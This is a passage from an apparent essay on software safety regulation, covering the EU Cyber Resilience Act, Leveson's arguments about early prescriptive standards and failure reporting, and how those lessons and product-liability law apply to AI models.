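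The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements that products must meet before they are sold. It covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, except those with their own rules, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from December 2027.

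The Act closes much of the gap in coverage, but its requirements concern security, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Its reporting duty could eventually provide some of the pooled records that software has lacked, although these will cover weaknesses that attackers use and not ordinary failures such as the fault in Volvo's brakes.

### Would early standards have helped?

Strict standards can delay a useful technology. Leveson gives the example of high-voltage electricity in Britain in the late nineteenth century. Regulations required more insulation than necessary, and critics blamed them for the high cost of installation and for Britain falling behind the United States. Many British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that accidents were common in America because it had so little regulation.

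A rigid software standard written in the 1980s could have required the wrong methods. Some manufacturers and certification agencies then relied on independently written versions of a program, but the versions turned out not to fail independently. A law requiring this method would have imposed a large cost for a benefit that nobody could calculate. Companies that met the law might also have felt no duty to do more. Leveson also warns that companies selling a particular technique may influence the committee that writes the standard.

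The claim that early standards would have done more harm than good is unproven, because nobody has compared the accidents they would have prevented with the products they would have delayed. The claim is most convincing for rules that prescribe a method. Leveson preferred general criteria that leave the choice of method to competent engineers. The claim is much weaker for compulsory failure reporting, which does not restrict how anyone designs a program. Decades of reports would also have helped later committees choose better rules.

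### How far the explanations apply to AI models

Several of the obstacles are greater for AI models than for ordinary software. New versions replace old ones quickly, so failure records soon go out of date. Engineers cannot trace most mistakes to a particular line of code. Many companies also build products on the same few models, so one fault could affect all their customers at once and cause an insurer the same problem as the CrowdStrike update did.

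Discontinuity applies differently to neural networks. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so in Parnas's terms it is more like a boiler than an ordinary program is. Continuity gives only limited assurance, though, because a small change in input can still change the output a lot, and the final classification still jumps between "stop sign" and "speed limit".

Collecting evidence should be easier in one respect, because many AI companies run their models on their own computers and can record how people use them without asking customers for reports. Developers do not get such records for models that customers run on their own machines. By the zero-failure rule, a company that checked three million randomly chosen answers and found no dangerous ones could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million were dangerous. That figure would hold only for that version of the model and that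 pattern of use, and only if people or other software judged the answers correctly.

The legal gap may also close sooner. The EU's Directive explicitly covers AI systems, and courts assessing a defect can consider a system's ability to keep learning after its release. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too, though it does not expect to report until late 2027. However, later in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.
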